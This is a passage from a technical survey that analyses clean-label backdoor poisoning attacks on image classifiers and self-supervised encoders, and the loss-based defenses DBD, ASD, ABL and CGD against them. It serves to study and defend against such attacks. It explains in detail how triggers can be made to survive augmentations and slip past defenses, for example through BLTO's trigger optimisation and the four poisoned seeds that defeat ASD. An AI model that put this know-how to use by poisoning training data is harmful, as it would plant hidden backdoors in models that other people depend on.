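To explain the difference, they add a trigger to target-class images and measure how confident a clean model remains in the correct class. Their mathematical bound on the attack's error gets looser as this confidence rises, which fits Turner and colleagues' argument that poisoned images should be hard to recognize. On ten ImageNet classes, the confidence was 0.33 for natural images with a pixel trigger and 0.45 for generated ones, which InvLBA lowered to 0.38. But on a dataset of pets, natural and generated images differed by only 0.01, which gives the explanation little support. Low confidence also can't be a requirement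 for every attack, because the Narcissus trigger is designed to increase it.

### What each attack requires

The table compares the attacks by what the attacker needs, whether the training data contain the trigger, and whether the design relies on a model. Souri and colleagues classify SIG as needing the victim's pre-trained model, but Barni and colleagues state that their attacker doesn't know that model, and the formula for the stripes doesn't use a model.

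| Attack | What the attacker needs | Trigger in the training images | Surrogate model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-consistent | Images from several classes; in the main tests, also the victim's architecture and training procedure | Yes, a clear or faint corner pattern | Yes for adversarial perturbations; a GAN for interpolation |
| SIG | Some target-class images | Yes, nearly invisible stripes | No |
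| Feature collision | The victim's encoder and the chosen test image | None; the attack has no trigger | No, uses the victim's encoder |
| Hidden-trigger | The victim's encoder and images from the source and target classes | No | No, uses the victim's encoder |
| Sleeper Agent | Labeled training images, but not the victim's architecture | No | Yes, and a poor match greatly weakens the attack |
| Narcissus | Target-class images and related public images | Yes, faint noise | Yes, but a close match is unnecessary |
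| COMBAT | Labeled images from all classes | Yes, faint noise that differs between images | Yes, plus a clean classifier |
| CTRL | Some target-class images | Yes, a practically invisible color pattern | No |
| InvLBA | The original dataset, control over image generation, and the victim's architecture | Yes, hidden in generated images | Yes, with the victim's architecture |

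## Why can the trigger stay tied to the target class after the labels are removed?

Suppose an attacker poisons 500 CIFAR-10 images (1% of the training set), with "bird" as the target class. In a dirty-label attack that picks images at random from all ten classes, about 50 of the 500 show a bird, so an image with the trigger is no more likely to show a bird than any other image. Only the false labels connect the trigger to birds, and the defender removes that connection by deleting them.

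In a clean-label attack, all 500 poisoned images (10% of the target class) show birds. Even after the labels are deleted, the trigger still appears with wings and beaks and never with a truck, and a network that learns from pixels alone can pick up this correlation.

Guo, Pintor and colleagues (2025) argue in *Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks* that DBD assumes a backdoor comes from the link between a trigger and false labels. When the poisons are correctly labeled, they say, label-free feature learning strengthens the link between the trigger and the content of the target class.

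DBD brings the labels back in its second stage, so a backdoor in a DBD model could still come from the labels. In *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering*, Zhou, Zhuo and colleagues (2026) attack a model that groups images without ever using labels, so labels can't be the cause. They find that a trigger still visible in both views of an image becomes tied to a region of feature space, and that triggered test images then end up in the wrong groups. The size of the effect depends on the dataset.

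### A defense that needs the poisons to be mislabeled

*Training Set Cleansing of Backdoor Poisoning by Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (Wang, Karami and colleagues, 2022) built a defense on the opposite expectation. The defense trains a SimCLR encoder on the poisoned images and compares each image's label with the labels of its nearest neighbors in feature space, using 2,500 neighbors on CIFAR-10. It rejects an image if its label differs from the most common label among its neighbors. If the vote is clear enough, it returns the image to the training set with that most common label.

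In a test with 1,000 BadNets poisons (2% of the training set, equal to 20% of the target class), this filter let through 3.2% of the poisons and kept 89% of the clean images. With relabeling, the attack success rate was 4.2%. The neighbor vote catches a triggered truck labeled "bird" because its neighbors are trucks, but a triggered bird with the same label passes because its neighbors are birds. Wang and colleagues define poisons as images from other classes, and all four attacks in their main comparison use false labels.

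They motivate the method with a calculation for a simple linear classifier, in which the score of class $c$ for an image $x$ is $w_c \cdot x$. Suppose training gives every image a margin of at least $\tau$, meaning that the score of its label exceeds all other scores by $\tau$ or more. Take a truck $x_s$ from the source class $s$, add the trigger $\Delta$, and label the result as the target class $t$. If the classifier also recognizes the clean truck with the same margin, then

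$$(w_t - w_s)\cdot(x_s + \Delta) \ge \tau \quad\text{and}\quad (w_s - w_t)\cdot x_s \ge \tau.$$

Adding the two gives

$$(w_t - w_s)\cdot \Delta \ge 2\tau.$$

The trigger has to cancel the lead of "truck" and then give "bird" an equally large lead. Wang and colleagues conclude that only mislabeling can link the trigger to "bird" that strongly.

Applying the same steps to a clean-label poison shows that this conclusion goes too far. Let $m$ be the margin by which a bird image already favors "bird" over class $s$ before the attacker adds the trigger. The trigger then has to satisfy

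$$(w_t - w_s)\cdot \Delta \ge \tau - m.$$

For an easily recognized bird, $m$ is at least $\tau$, and the classifier can ignore the trigger. But the label-consistent attack tries to distort the bird until $m = -\tau$. If it succeeds, the trigger again needs a lead of $2\tau$, even though every label is correct.

The calculation also covers only training with labels. For the label-free encoder, Wang and colleagues rely on the hypothesis that the trigger should hardly change an image's features because it changes the image only slightly. But the encoder learned CTRL's trigger even though that trigger is practically invisible.

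### The trigger has to survive in both views

For a trigger that appears only on birds to create a backdoor, the encoder has to keep the trigger in its features despite the random crops and color changes, and the trigger then has to move images of other classes towards the target class.

If a pattern is visible in only one of SimCLR's two views of an image, an encoder that responds to it makes the views' representations less similar. Training therefore discourages features that random alterations often remove, and Huang and colleagues rely on this to keep triggers out of the encoder.

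Whether this works depends on the trigger. In Li and colleagues' tests of CTRL, the square patch did no better than chance in a fixed corner. When it was placed at random positions, which more crops preserve, its ASR rose to 33.2% with SimCLR, 46.2% with BYOL, and 53.1% with SimSiam, another self-supervised method. CTRL's own pattern had a higher ASR with all three. On a SimCLR encoder trained without poisons, CTRL's trigger had an ASR of 9.9%, which is the chance level here because Li and colleagues include test images of the target class.

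The experiments altered images less than the original SimCLR did. Crops kept at least 20% of the image's area instead of 8%, and the experiments left out blur, which could weaken a fine pattern. But they turned a fifth of the views gray, which removes CTRL's trigger because it exists only in the color channels. Both views keep their color in about 64% of pairs ($0.8^2$), which was evidently enough for the attack to work.

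A defender can also choose alterations that separate the trigger from the target class. In *Defending Against Patch-based Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, Tejankar, Sanjabi and colleagues (2023) tried i-CutMix, which pastes a piece of one training image into another, so the trigger can appear next to content from any class. This made the attack less effective but didn't fully stop it.

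### Does the encoder store the trigger separately or as part of the bird?

An encoder that keeps the trigger can store it as a separate feature, roughly "this image contains the pattern". Or it can merge the trigger with the features of the target class, so that adding the pattern to any image makes its features more like a bird's.

Either kind of feature has to outweigh the evidence for the image's true class. In a made-up example, a classifier scores a photo of a truck without the trigger 4 logits higher for "truck" than for "bird", where logits are the scores it turns into probabilities. The classifier gives the trigger feature a weight of 3 in favor of "bird". If the encoder's response to the trigger is $r$, "bird" trails by $4 - 3r$.

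| Encoder's response to the trigger | Logits added to "bird" | Result | Probability of "bird" if only these two classes compete |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.6 | "Bird" trails by 3.4 | 3% |
| 2 | 6 | "Bird" leads by 2 | 88% |

The attack succeeds once the response exceeds 4/3. Below that, the encoder has learned the trigger, but the truck stays a truck.

The classifier also has to learn the weight of 3. If the trigger has its own feature, the classifier can learn to connect it to "bird" only from the labels of the poisons. Triggered trucks labeled "bird" strengthen this connection a lot because no other feature predicts their label, while triggered birds strengthen it only a little because the classifier already recognizes most of them. A separate trigger feature is therefore useful to a dirty-label attacker too, perhaps more than to a clean-label one.

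If the encoder has merged the trigger with bird features, the classifier learns to link those features to the bird class from the thousands of clean bird images. The backdoor then doesn't need the poisons' labels, and it would remain even if a defender deleted every poison after training the encoder. Only poisons that show the trigger and the target class together can cause this kind of merging, so it is specific to clean-label attacks.

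Separate trigger features do occur. Tejankar and colleagues studied an attack that pastes a patch on half or all of the images in one ImageNet category (0.5% or 1% of the training set). The patch tends to make poisoned images group together in feature space. To exploit this, their defense cuts a suspicious patch out of an image, pastes it into images from other groups, and counts how many switch to the first image's group. After further training on the most suspicious patches, the defense found about 98% of the poisoned images. They present the link between the patch and the target category only as a hypothesis.

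A separate feature would also explain why two dirty-label attacks, Blend and BPP, defeated DBD in the retest by Xu and colleagues. BPP reached an ASR of 99.9%. Merging can't explain these results, because dirty-label triggers don't appear mainly on images of the target class. The encoder could still have recorded the triggers, and the classifier could have connected them to the target class when it was trained with labels. Xu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

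### Evidence that the trigger merges with the target class

The CTRL experiments show that a backdoor can work without any labeled poisons. Li and colleagues trained the classifier on only 50 clean images per class, none with the trigger, so the connection between the trigger and the target class must already have been in the encoder. The ASR even rose when they used more clean images. When they fine-tuned the whole network on clean images, rather than only the classifier, the ASR fell from 86.3% to 71.7%, so the connection also survived some retraining of the encoder.

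Li and colleagues explain the merging with a simplified model. They treat the features of a poisoned bird $x_*$ as a mixture of the features of the bird $x$ and the trigger $r$:

$$f(x_*) = (1-\alpha)f(x) + \alpha f(r).$$

The weight $\alpha$ is larger for a stronger trigger. Contrastive learning, the family of methods that includes SimCLR, increases the similarity between two views $x_*$ and $x_*^+$ of the poisoned bird. Multiplying out this similarity gives

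$$(1-\alpha)^2 f(x)\cdot f(x^+) + \alpha^2 f(r)\cdot f(r^+) + \alpha(1-\alpha)\big[f(x)\cdot f(r^+) + f(r)\cdot f(x^+)\big].$$

The first term matches the bird with itself, and the second matches the trigger with itself. The last term matches the bird with the trigger, and its weight is largest when the two contribute equally.

From this model they derive a lower bound on the average similarity between a triggered image of another class and a clean image of the target class:

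$$\alpha - \frac{\epsilon}{2(1-\alpha)}.$$

Here $\epsilon$ measures how far the two views are from a perfect match. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the bound is 0.04 at $\alpha = 0.1$, rises to 0.55 at $\alpha = 0.78$, and falls to $-0.05$ at $\alpha = 0.95$, so a trigger can be too weak or too strong.

The derivation shows less than it seems to, because its assumptions of a mixture and a near-perfect match together come close to assuming that the trigger and the bird have merged. All features in the model have length 1, and a mixture of two such vectors has a length close to 1 only if they point in nearly the same direction. A falling lower bound also doesn't prove that the similarity itself falls.

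Li and colleagues' measurements are more convincing. They added the trigger to 1,000 test images from all classes and found each image's 100 nearest neighbors among clean training-style views. As they made the trigger stronger, the share of neighbors from the target class rose from about 0 to 100% and then fell back to 0. The attack success rate rose and fell in the same way, but at higher trigger strengths. In a model trained with labels, it rose to about 100% and stayed there.

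Li, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks*, found the same rise and fall with a square patch. They varied its width on images 32 pixels wide:

| Patch width in pixels | ASR with SimCLR | ASR with BYOL | ASR with MoCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.8% | 10.7% | 9.7% |
| 5 | 57.0% | 34.6% | 45.6% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 65.6% | 64.3% |
| 15 | 0.0% | 2.0% | 18.1% |
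| 20 | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.8% |

A one-pixel patch does no better than chance. A very large patch covers so much of the poisoned image that few features of the target class remain for the encoder to associate with the trigger. The near-zero rates suggest that even triggered images of the target class are no longer assigned to that class, as would be expected if the encoder had mapped the trigger to a separate region.

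The same study compared the effects of training with and without labels on correctly labeled poisons. After training with labels, the poisons formed a cluster apart from the clean images of the target class, even though both had the same label. After contrastive learning, which uses no labels, the two groups overlapped. With MoCo on CIFAR-100, poisons made up about 31% of the nearest neighbors of clean target-class images, roughly the same share as other clean images of that class.

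Li and colleagues found similar evidence by pruning neurons that clean images rarely activate. In a model trained with labels, removing about 240 of these neurons reduced the attack success rate to zero with little loss of accuracy. In a model trained by contrastive learning, pruning lowered the attack success rate and clean accuracy together, so the trigger activated many of the same neurons as ordinary images.

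Perhaps the clearest evidence comes from classifiers that don't include the target class. In the CTRL experiments, Li and colleagues poisoned images of trucks, then trained a classifier for a different set of classes on top of the encoder. The classifier tended to label triggered images as "bus", "pickup truck" or "train". If the encoder had stored the trigger as an unrelated pattern, there would be no reason to expect vehicle labels.

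The merging is only partial, though. In the 2023 study, triggered images were much closer to each other than clean images within any class were. They seem to form a dense cluster inside or next to the target class, so a trigger can have its own feature and still pull images towards the target.

*DEFUSE* (Chen, Gui and colleagues, 2026) uses an image generator to turn an encoder's features back into pictures. Features of clean images usually give a picture with the same content as the original. Features of triggered images are more likely to give a picture of the target class, which would fit merged features, or a meaningless picture, which would fit separate ones. Some of the attackers in the paper control the training itself, so these results do not show how often poisoned data alone leads to merged or separate features.

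### Why some triggers still fail

Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Repurposing and Evaluating the (In)Feasibility of Dataset Poisoning enabled Watermarking*, tested six attacks on self-supervised learning under the same conditions. They poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10, with "truck" as the target class, and trained encoders of the same architecture with four methods. CTRL's attack success rate was 97.9% with SimCLR, 93.2% with SimSiam, about 66% with BYOL and about 10% (chance level) with MoCo v2. On a set of 100 ImageNet classes, CTRL failed almost completely with all four methods.

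The failure with MoCo v2 is surprising because the 2023 study by Li and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 89.1% on CIFAR-10 with the original MoCo and the same kind of trigger. The two studies used different versions of MoCo and different target classes, but Dai and colleagues don't isolate the cause. The choice between SimCLR and MoCo v2 made little difference when Huang and colleagues tested DBD, but with a trigger like CTRL's, it could determine whether the encoder contains a backdoor.

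Dai and colleagues also tested CorruptEncoder, an attack that places the trigger beside an object of the target class in one image. One random crop may then contain only the object and another only the trigger, and the encoder learns to match the two crops. The ASR stayed around 10% with all four methods. Dai and colleagues attribute this to the many clean trucks in the training set, which keep the encoder from learning a stable link between trucks and the trigger. Noisy Alignment, a later attack with a similar layout, had an ASR above 88% with all four, so clean trucks do not always prevent a backdoor.

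Dai and colleagues observed that triggered images lie close together whatever class they come from, even with CorruptEncoder, and they describe this as common to the attacks they studied. A low attack success rate (ASR) can therefore mean that the encoder learned the trigger but placed triggered images too far from the target class. *Backdoor Contrastive Learning via Bi-level Trigger Optimization* (2024) identifies the same weakness in earlier attacks, whose triggers don't bring images close enough to that class.

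BLTO, the attack in that paper, optimizes for this directly. The attacker trains a surrogate encoder on data with the current trigger, adjusts the trigger so that images containing it move closer to the target class, and repeats both steps. The process includes random alterations, so the trigger has to work despite them. In the tests by Dai and colleagues, BLTO's ASR was between 90.8% and 92.8% with all four methods. The encoders tested were newly trained and the attacker had never seen them, although they shared one architecture.

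### Feature collisions depend on the encoder

The hidden-trigger attack needs a different explanation because its training images don't contain the trigger. They show birds whose features, in one particular encoder, closely match those of dogs with the trigger added. The link between the trigger and the target class therefore lies in how that encoder maps pixels to features, rather than in the pixels themselves.

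If the defender uses the same encoder and keeps it frozen, the collision remains and the attack can work as designed. This could happen to a defender who downloads a public encoder to avoid training one, even if its makers never used labels.

A freshly trained encoder has different weights, and nothing in its training forces it to map the altered bird to the same place as a triggered dog, so the collision may disappear. Plain feature collisions failed or nearly failed when Shafahi, Souri and their colleagues trained the whole network with labels. Those tests suggest, but do not establish, that collisions would also fail with label-free training.

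A surviving collision can also make the poison easier to find. If the frozen encoder places the altered bird among dogs, its label differs from those of its neighbors, as a dirty-label poison's would, and the filter by Wang and colleagues would reject it. The attacker avoids this only if the encoder places triggered dogs some distance from clean ones.

Sleeper Agent has a similar problem with label-free training because its poisons imitate the gradient of a mislabeled image, which an encoder trained without labels never computes. BLTO also relies on a surrogate, but its trigger appears in the training images and the attacker optimizes it for contrastive learning, so a new encoder can relearn the link between the trigger and the target class.

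### Do label-consistent poisons stay with their class?

In an appendix, Huang and colleagues argue that DBD might stop a clean-label attack because the label-consistent attack's adversarial perturbations make birds look like images of various other classes to a network, though not to a person. Label-free feature learning should then scatter the poisons across feature space, much as it does dirty-label poisons.

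If that is right, the trigger no longer appears mainly with bird features. One poisoned image resembles a horse to the encoder, another a truck and a third a ship, so the trigger has no single class to merge with. Their label "bird" would also differ from the labels of the images around them.

This explanation is hard to reconcile with Huang and colleagues' description of their own feature maps, where the poisons of both attacks lie close to images of their true class. For a label-consistent poison, the true class is the target class. Poisons that lie close to the clean birds should merge with them more easily than scattered poisons would.

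Both descriptions could be partly true if some poisons stay with the birds and others move away. A two-dimensional map can distort distances, so it is a poor way to settle this. It would be more informative to count the classes of each poison's nearest neighbors in the original feature space, as Li and colleagues did for CTRL. Testing perturbed birds without the trigger would also help show whether the perturbations alone cause the scattering.

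The perturbations also may not have this effect on every encoder. The attacker designs them to fool a classifier trained with labels, while DBD trains a new encoder without labels, on images that have been strongly and randomly altered. Even against victims that trained with labels, the perturbations worked less well when Turner and colleagues made them with a different type of network from the victim's.

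Even if the explanation is correct for the label-consistent attack, it doesn't extend to SIG or CTRL, which add a pattern but no adversarial perturbation. The encoder should still place their poisoned bird images near other images labeled "bird".

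## Can training loss tell a correctly labeled poison from a clean image?

Suppose a defender runs DBD on CIFAR-10 data in which an attacker has added a trigger to some of the bird images. After stage 1, the encoder has placed one triggered bird near the clean ones. The defender then trains the classifier on all the labels and ranks the 50,000 images by loss. A triggered truck labeled "bird" would probably have one of the highest losses. The triggered bird is correctly labeled, so its loss depends on how well the model recognizes the bird and whether it has already linked the trigger to "bird".

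### If the loss is low, the poison keeps its label

A low loss puts the triggered bird in the trusted pool. Stage 3 then trains the whole network on it with the label "bird". This includes the encoder, which DBD had trained without labels until then. If the encoder learned nothing about the trigger in stage 1, it can still learn it in stage 3.

A single low-loss poison changes the model little because its gradient is small. Poisons that could change it more, such as the distorted birds of the label-consistent attack, tend to have higher losses, so DBD is more likely to discard their labels. But DBD keeps the labels of the half of the data with the lowest losses, however high those losses are, so poisons with a moderate loss can still keep their labels. And if the encoder merged the trigger with bird features in stage 1, the backdoor doesn't need the poisons' labels.

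If the network starts to link the trigger to "bird" in stage 3, the repeated splits let in more and more of the poisons. Dirty-label poisons can start the same cycle, but the mismatch between their content and their label makes it harder to start.

### If the loss is high, the model may guess the same label

When an image has a high loss, the defender removes its label and the model guesses a new one. If the model guesses correctly, a mislabeled truck with the trigger loses its false label, but a correctly labeled bird with the trigger gets its "bird" label back.

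*The Perils of Learning From Unlabeled Data* (Shejwalkar, Lyu and Houmansadr, 2022) presents an attack based on this effect. It targets ordinary semi-supervised learning, where the developer has a small set of carefully checked labels and a large set of unlabeled images. The attacker can poison only the unlabeled images, and adds a trigger to some images of the target class. The poison has no effect until the model is good enough to label these images correctly. The model then starts training on them with the target label, and the trigger is easier to learn than the images' content.

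Shejwalkar and colleagues report an ASR above 80% on CIFAR-10 with poisons making up 0.2% of the training data, or about 2% of the target class. The five learning algorithms they tested include MixMatch, which DBD uses in stage 3. Their attack shows that a backdoor can form even if every poison loses its label and the trusted pool is clean. *Rethinking Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks in the Context of Semi-Supervised Learning* (2022) describes the same weakness in general terms: an attacker benefits from influencing the pseudo-labels because they replace the training labels.

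This doesn't happen with every clean-label attack. Shejwalkar and colleagues first tried five existing attacks on the same algorithms, and all failed. They concluded that the poisons should come from the target class and that the trigger should cover the whole image, with a repeating pattern so that it survives random noise. Their own trigger is a fixed grid.

A wrong guess, however, protects the model. If the model mistakes a distorted bird for a horse, training links the trigger to "horse", and the next distorted bird may link it to "ship". This is a problem for the label-consistent attack, because the distortions that make the model rely on the trigger can also cause wrong guesses. SIG and CTRL largely avoid this problem.

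### Which way do the poisons go?

Huang and colleagues counted where DBD's second stage put label-consistent poisons. The target class was "cat", and 1,250 of the 5,000 cats were poisons (25% of the class, 2.5% of the training set). They wanted to compare DBD with methods that detect poisons, so they ranked the cats by loss and measured the share of poisons among the 375, 750, 1,500 and 2,250 most suspicious. Subtracting each count from the next gives the share in each part of the ranking:

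| Cats, from highest loss to lowest | Poisons | Share of poisons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 375 | 163 | 43.5% |
| 376 to 750 | 115 | 30.7% |
| 751 to 1,500 | 239 | 31.9% |
| 1,501 to 2,250 | 215 | 28.7% |
| 2,251 to 5,000 | 518 | 18.8% |

Of the 2,250 cats that DBD ranked as most suspicious, 732 (32.5%) were poisons, compared with the 25% expected by chance. The loss therefore helps identify these poisons, but not much. With BadNets, all of the 375 most suspicious images were poisons. DBD still did better on the cats than spectral signatures, a detection method that looks for unusual directions in feature space. Only 13.8% of the 2,250 cats that spectral signatures ranked as most suspicious were poisons, which is worse than chance.

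A second count looks much better for DBD. Only 13 of the 1,250 poisons entered the trusted pool of 25,000 images, whereas a random half of the data would contain about 625. This is hard to reconcile with the first count, which implies that if the pool contained the 2,500 cats with the lowest losses, roughly 470 of them would be poisons.

Both counts could be right if the pool contained very few cats. DBD ranks the images of all classes together, and cats are hard to recognize because they look like dogs. If most cats have a higher loss than the typical image, most of them lose their labels whether or not they contain a trigger. If poisons made up 18.8% of the trusted cats, 13 poisons would mean only about 70 trusted cats in total. If the share among these easiest cats were 5%, the total would be 260.

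This explanation is only an inference without a count of the trusted cats. If it is correct, the pool was clean largely because the target class was hard, and an attacker who chose an easier class could get many more poisons into the pool. When Gao tested his own defense, described below, against the label-consistent attack, the ASR was at most 1.4% for each of five target classes, so his defense did not depend on a hard class. But the ASR doesn't measure how many poisons the pool contained.

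The counts also mean that 99% of the poisons lost their labels, at least in the first split. Any backdoor would have had to form mostly through guessed labels, and in this test none formed. Either the guessed labels were wrong or something else in stage 3 weakened the trigger.

### How crops, mixing and averaged guesses weaken the trigger

MixMatch alters both labeled and unlabeled images during training, so it can interfere with a poison in either pool. Random crops remove a small corner trigger from some versions of an image, so the model has to recognize the bird without it at least some of the time.

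Averaging helps when the model recognizes the trigger better than the bird. For example, a model that has begun to learn the trigger might be given two versions of a distorted bird image. It predicts 90% bird and 10% horse for the version with the trigger visible, but 20% bird and 80% horse for the version where cropping has removed the trigger. The average is 55% bird, which sharpening raises to about 60%. Sharpening the first prediction alone would give 99% bird. If the bird is easy to recognize, however, the model predicts bird for both versions and averaging changes nothing.

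Mixing images combines the trigger with content from other classes. An equal blend of a triggered bird image and a truck image has a fainter trigger and a label that is half "bird" and half "truck". This makes the trigger a less reliable sign of a bird, but the two remain associated because the label's share of "bird" shrinks along with the trigger's strength.

To measure the effect of mixing without splitting, Gao trained networks with CutMix, which combines images as i-CutMix does and divides the label between the two classes. CutMix reduced the ASR of the label-consistent attack to 1.1%, from 99.9% without a defense. But it left the ASR of BadNets, which used the same 2-by-2-pixel trigger, at 99.9%, and the ASRs of four other dirty-label attacks also stayed above 99%.

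This is probably because correctly labeled poisons only weakly reward learning the trigger, and mixing can outweigh that reward. BadNets also had twice as many poisons, which may explain part of the gap. Mixing alone can produce a low ASR for the label-consistent attack, so a low ASR is poor evidence that a defense has sorted the images well.

These measures have limits. In *Towards Understanding How Self-training Tolerates Data Backdoor Poisoning*, Pal, Wang and colleagues (2023) started with a model that already had a clean-label backdoor. They had trained it on a fifth of CIFAR-10, where poisons made up 5% of the images and half of the target class. The model then guessed labels for these images and for the rest of the dataset, where poisons made up 2.5% of the images and a quarter of the target class. A new round of training used only the guessed labels. Without strong alterations, this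 lowered the attack success rate only from 99.63% to 98.57%.

Pal and colleagues then cropped the originally labeled images to half their size and flipped them upside down before the model made its predictions. This reduced the ASR to 44.90%, but it also considerably reduced clean accuracy, from 81.40% to 73.39%. Strong alterations can thus weaken an existing backdoor without removing it. The trigger was a 5-by-5-pixel patch in a corner, which crops can cut off, whereas part of the grid used by Shejwalkar and colleagues remains in every crop.

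### ASD starts with a few clean images

Gao sees two weaknesses in DBD. Its second stage trains the classifier on every label, including those of the poisons, and its split cannot tell poisons from clean images that are hard to learn. His defense, adaptively splitting dataset-based defense (ASD), doesn't have a separate stage of label-free feature learning. It starts with ten clean images per class and lets the trusted pool grow from there. All other images start without labels, and MixMatch trains the network on both pools throughout. On CIFAR-10 this takes 120 epochs:

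1. **Epochs 1 to 60.** The 100 clean images, or seeds, stay in the trusted pool. Every five epochs, the pool's quota grows by ten images per class, and ASD fills it with the images that have the lowest symmetric cross-entropy in their class. By the end, the pool has roughly 1,200 images.
2. **Epochs 61 to 90.** ASD ranks all images together and trusts the half with the lowest loss, as DBD does.
3. **Epochs 91 to 120.** ASD makes a temporary copy of the network, trains it for one epoch on the whole dataset with all the original labels, and trusts the half of the images whose loss has fallen least. It then discards the copy and repeats the step in the next epoch.

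The quotas in the first step keep the small pool balanced. Without them, the easiest classes fill the pool and accuracy falls sharply. But quotas also guarantee places for the target class, so a bird image with the trigger only has to be easier than other bird images, rather than easier than the average image. The second step drops the quotas and so removes this guarantee. When Gao kept them in the second step, BadNets defeated the defense at a poisoning rate of 20% (twice as many poisons as the target class has images).

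The last step is meant to recover hard clean images. After 90 epochs, an unusual photo of a bird can have as high a loss as a triggered truck labeled "bird". One epoch of training with labels separates them, at least for BadNets. The copy quickly learns the trigger, and the poisons' losses fall to almost zero, while the unusual bird remains hard. If $\theta$ are the weights of the network and $\theta'$ those of the copy, ASD computes

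$$\Delta_i = \ell(f_\theta(x_i), y_i) - \ell(f_{\theta'}(x_i), y_i)$$

for each image and trusts the images with the smallest $\Delta_i$.

The formula has a consequence for clean-label poisons, although this is an inference and not something that Gao measured. A loss cannot fall below zero, so $\Delta_i$ can never be larger than the loss the image had before. If the network already fits a triggered bird well, that bird has almost no loss left to lose. The made-up values below show what this does to the ranking:

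| Image and its label | Loss before | Loss after | Fall | ASD's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear bird, "bird" | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | Trust |
| Unusual bird, "bird" | 4.0 | 3.6 | 0.4 | Trust |
| Triggered truck, "bird" | 4.3 | 0.2 | 4.1 | Remove label |
| Triggered distorted bird, "bird" | 4.0 | 0.3 | 3.7 | Remove label |
| Triggered clear bird, "bird" | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | Trust |

A test based on training loss can catch a correctly labeled poison before the network has fitted it. If a bird image with a trigger is easy to recognize, its loss is similar to a clean image's. The same is true of any poison whose trigger the network has already learned, so the test is least useful once a backdoor exists.

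### Four bad seeds are enough

ASD depends on its seeds, and Gao tested what happens if some of them are poisons. For the label-consistent attack (again 25% of the target class and 2.5% of the training set), the results were:

| Poisons among the 100 seeds | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9% | 93.1% |
| 1 | 1.3% | 93.5% |
| 2 | 2.5% | 91.3% |
| 3 | 1.5% | 93.7% |
| 4 | 98.9% | 93.2% |

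Four poisons are only 4% of the seeds, but they make up four of the ten seeds for the target class because label-consistent poisons always have the target label. The seeds stay in the pool for 60 epochs, and the network trains on them repeatedly while the pool is small. It can learn the trigger from them, and other triggered images of the class then have low losses and fill the next quotas. This would explain why the ASR jumps instead of rising gradually. The exact threshold may be partly luck, since each result is a single number and the ASR was lower with three poisons than with two.

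Clean accuracy is about the same with four poisoned seeds as with none, so checking it would not reveal the poisoning. Four poisoned seeds also raised the ASR of Blend to 99.9%, so the weakness is not specific to clean-label attacks. The ASR stayed low for BadNets (1.3%) and for WaNet (5.4%), an attack that slightly warps the image.

When Gao let the pool grow faster, accuracy rose sooner, but many poisons entered the pool and the defense failed, especially against WaNet and the label-consistent attack. A defender who has no clean images of the right classes can start with 100 images from ImageNet. The network first trains on these and the unlabeled CIFAR-10 images, and then its classifier trains for one epoch on all the CIFAR-10 labels. With this start, the label-consistent attack had an attack success rate of 2.8%.

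### ABL distrusts the images that are learned first

DBD and ASD both treat a low loss as a reason to trust an image, while an earlier defense, *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, treats it as a reason to suspect it. Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) trained ordinary networks on CIFAR-10 with nine attacks and compared the average losses of poisons and clean images. The poisons' loss fell faster in every case. It was close to zero after two epochs for six attacks, including the label-consistent one, but took longer for the other three, including SIG.

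The test made this pattern unusually easy to see for clean-label attacks because each attack used 5,000 poisons (10% of the training set), as many images as the target class has. If nearly every image in a class contains the trigger, the trigger predicts that class almost perfectly, and a network can learn it before it learns the class's own features.

Their defense, ABL, lets the network learn the backdoor and then uses the backdoor to find some of the poisons. It runs for 100 epochs and needs no clean images. For the first 20 epochs, the loss for each image is

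$$\mathrm{sign}(\ell - \gamma)\,\ell, \qquad \gamma = 0.5,$$

where $\ell$ is the cross-entropy. Above 0.5, training lowers the loss as usual. Below 0.5, the sign changes and training pushes the loss back up. Clean images therefore stay around 0.5, which corresponds to a probability of about 61% for the correct class. The poisons' losses fall so fast that they drop well below the threshold anyway.

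After epoch 20, ABL sets aside the 1% of images with the lowest loss, or 500 images. It trains on the full dataset for another 60 epochs to restore accuracy. In the last 20 epochs, it minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{rest}}[\ell] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{isolated}}[\ell],$$

so the network keeps learning the rest of the data while its loss on the isolated images increases. All poisons share a trigger, so unlearning it on a few hundred of them can be enough, even if thousands more remain in the data with their labels.

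The threshold is essential because, without it, many clean images also have a low loss by epoch 20. In a BadNets test where 10% of the training set was poisoned, all of the isolated images were poisons with the threshold, but only 26% were without it. A low loss is therefore a weak sign of poisoning unless training keeps the loss of clean images from falling as far. Li and colleagues also warn against deleting low-loss images early in training, because some poisons still have a high loss then and some attacks need only 50 to 100 poisons.

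With 500 poisons (1% of the training set, 10% of the target class), ABL reduced the ASR from 62.13% to 0.01% for SIG and from 54.39% to 0% for the label-consistent attack. The comparison somewhat favors ABL, because crops and flips can weaken a backdoor and the undefended networks trained without them. ABL used both during its middle 60 epochs, along with cutout, which hides a random square of each image. These alterations may explain part of the result for the label-consistent attack, but are less likely to explain the result for SIG, whose stripes cover the whole image.

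### The same low loss leads to opposite decisions

If a bird image containing the trigger has one of the lowest losses in the dataset, DBD and ASD keep its label and train on it, while ABL isolates it and makes the network unlearn it. CGD, the CLIP-based defense by Xu and colleagues, also treats it as suspect. It trains an ordinary network, ranks the images by loss after epoch 5, and unlearns the 10% with the lowest loss, along with images whose labels are unlikely according to CLIP.

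| Defense | Which network supplies the loss | What a low loss leads to |
|---|---|---|
| DBD | A classifier on a label-free encoder, later the whole network | The lowest 50% keep their labels |
| ASD | A network that starts from 100 clean images | The lowest in each class, then the lowest 50% overall, keep their labels |
| ABL | A network trained on all labels, with a loss threshold | The network unlearns the lowest 1% |
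| CGD | A network trained on all labels for 5 epochs | The network unlearns the lowest 10%, and the next 10% are not trusted |

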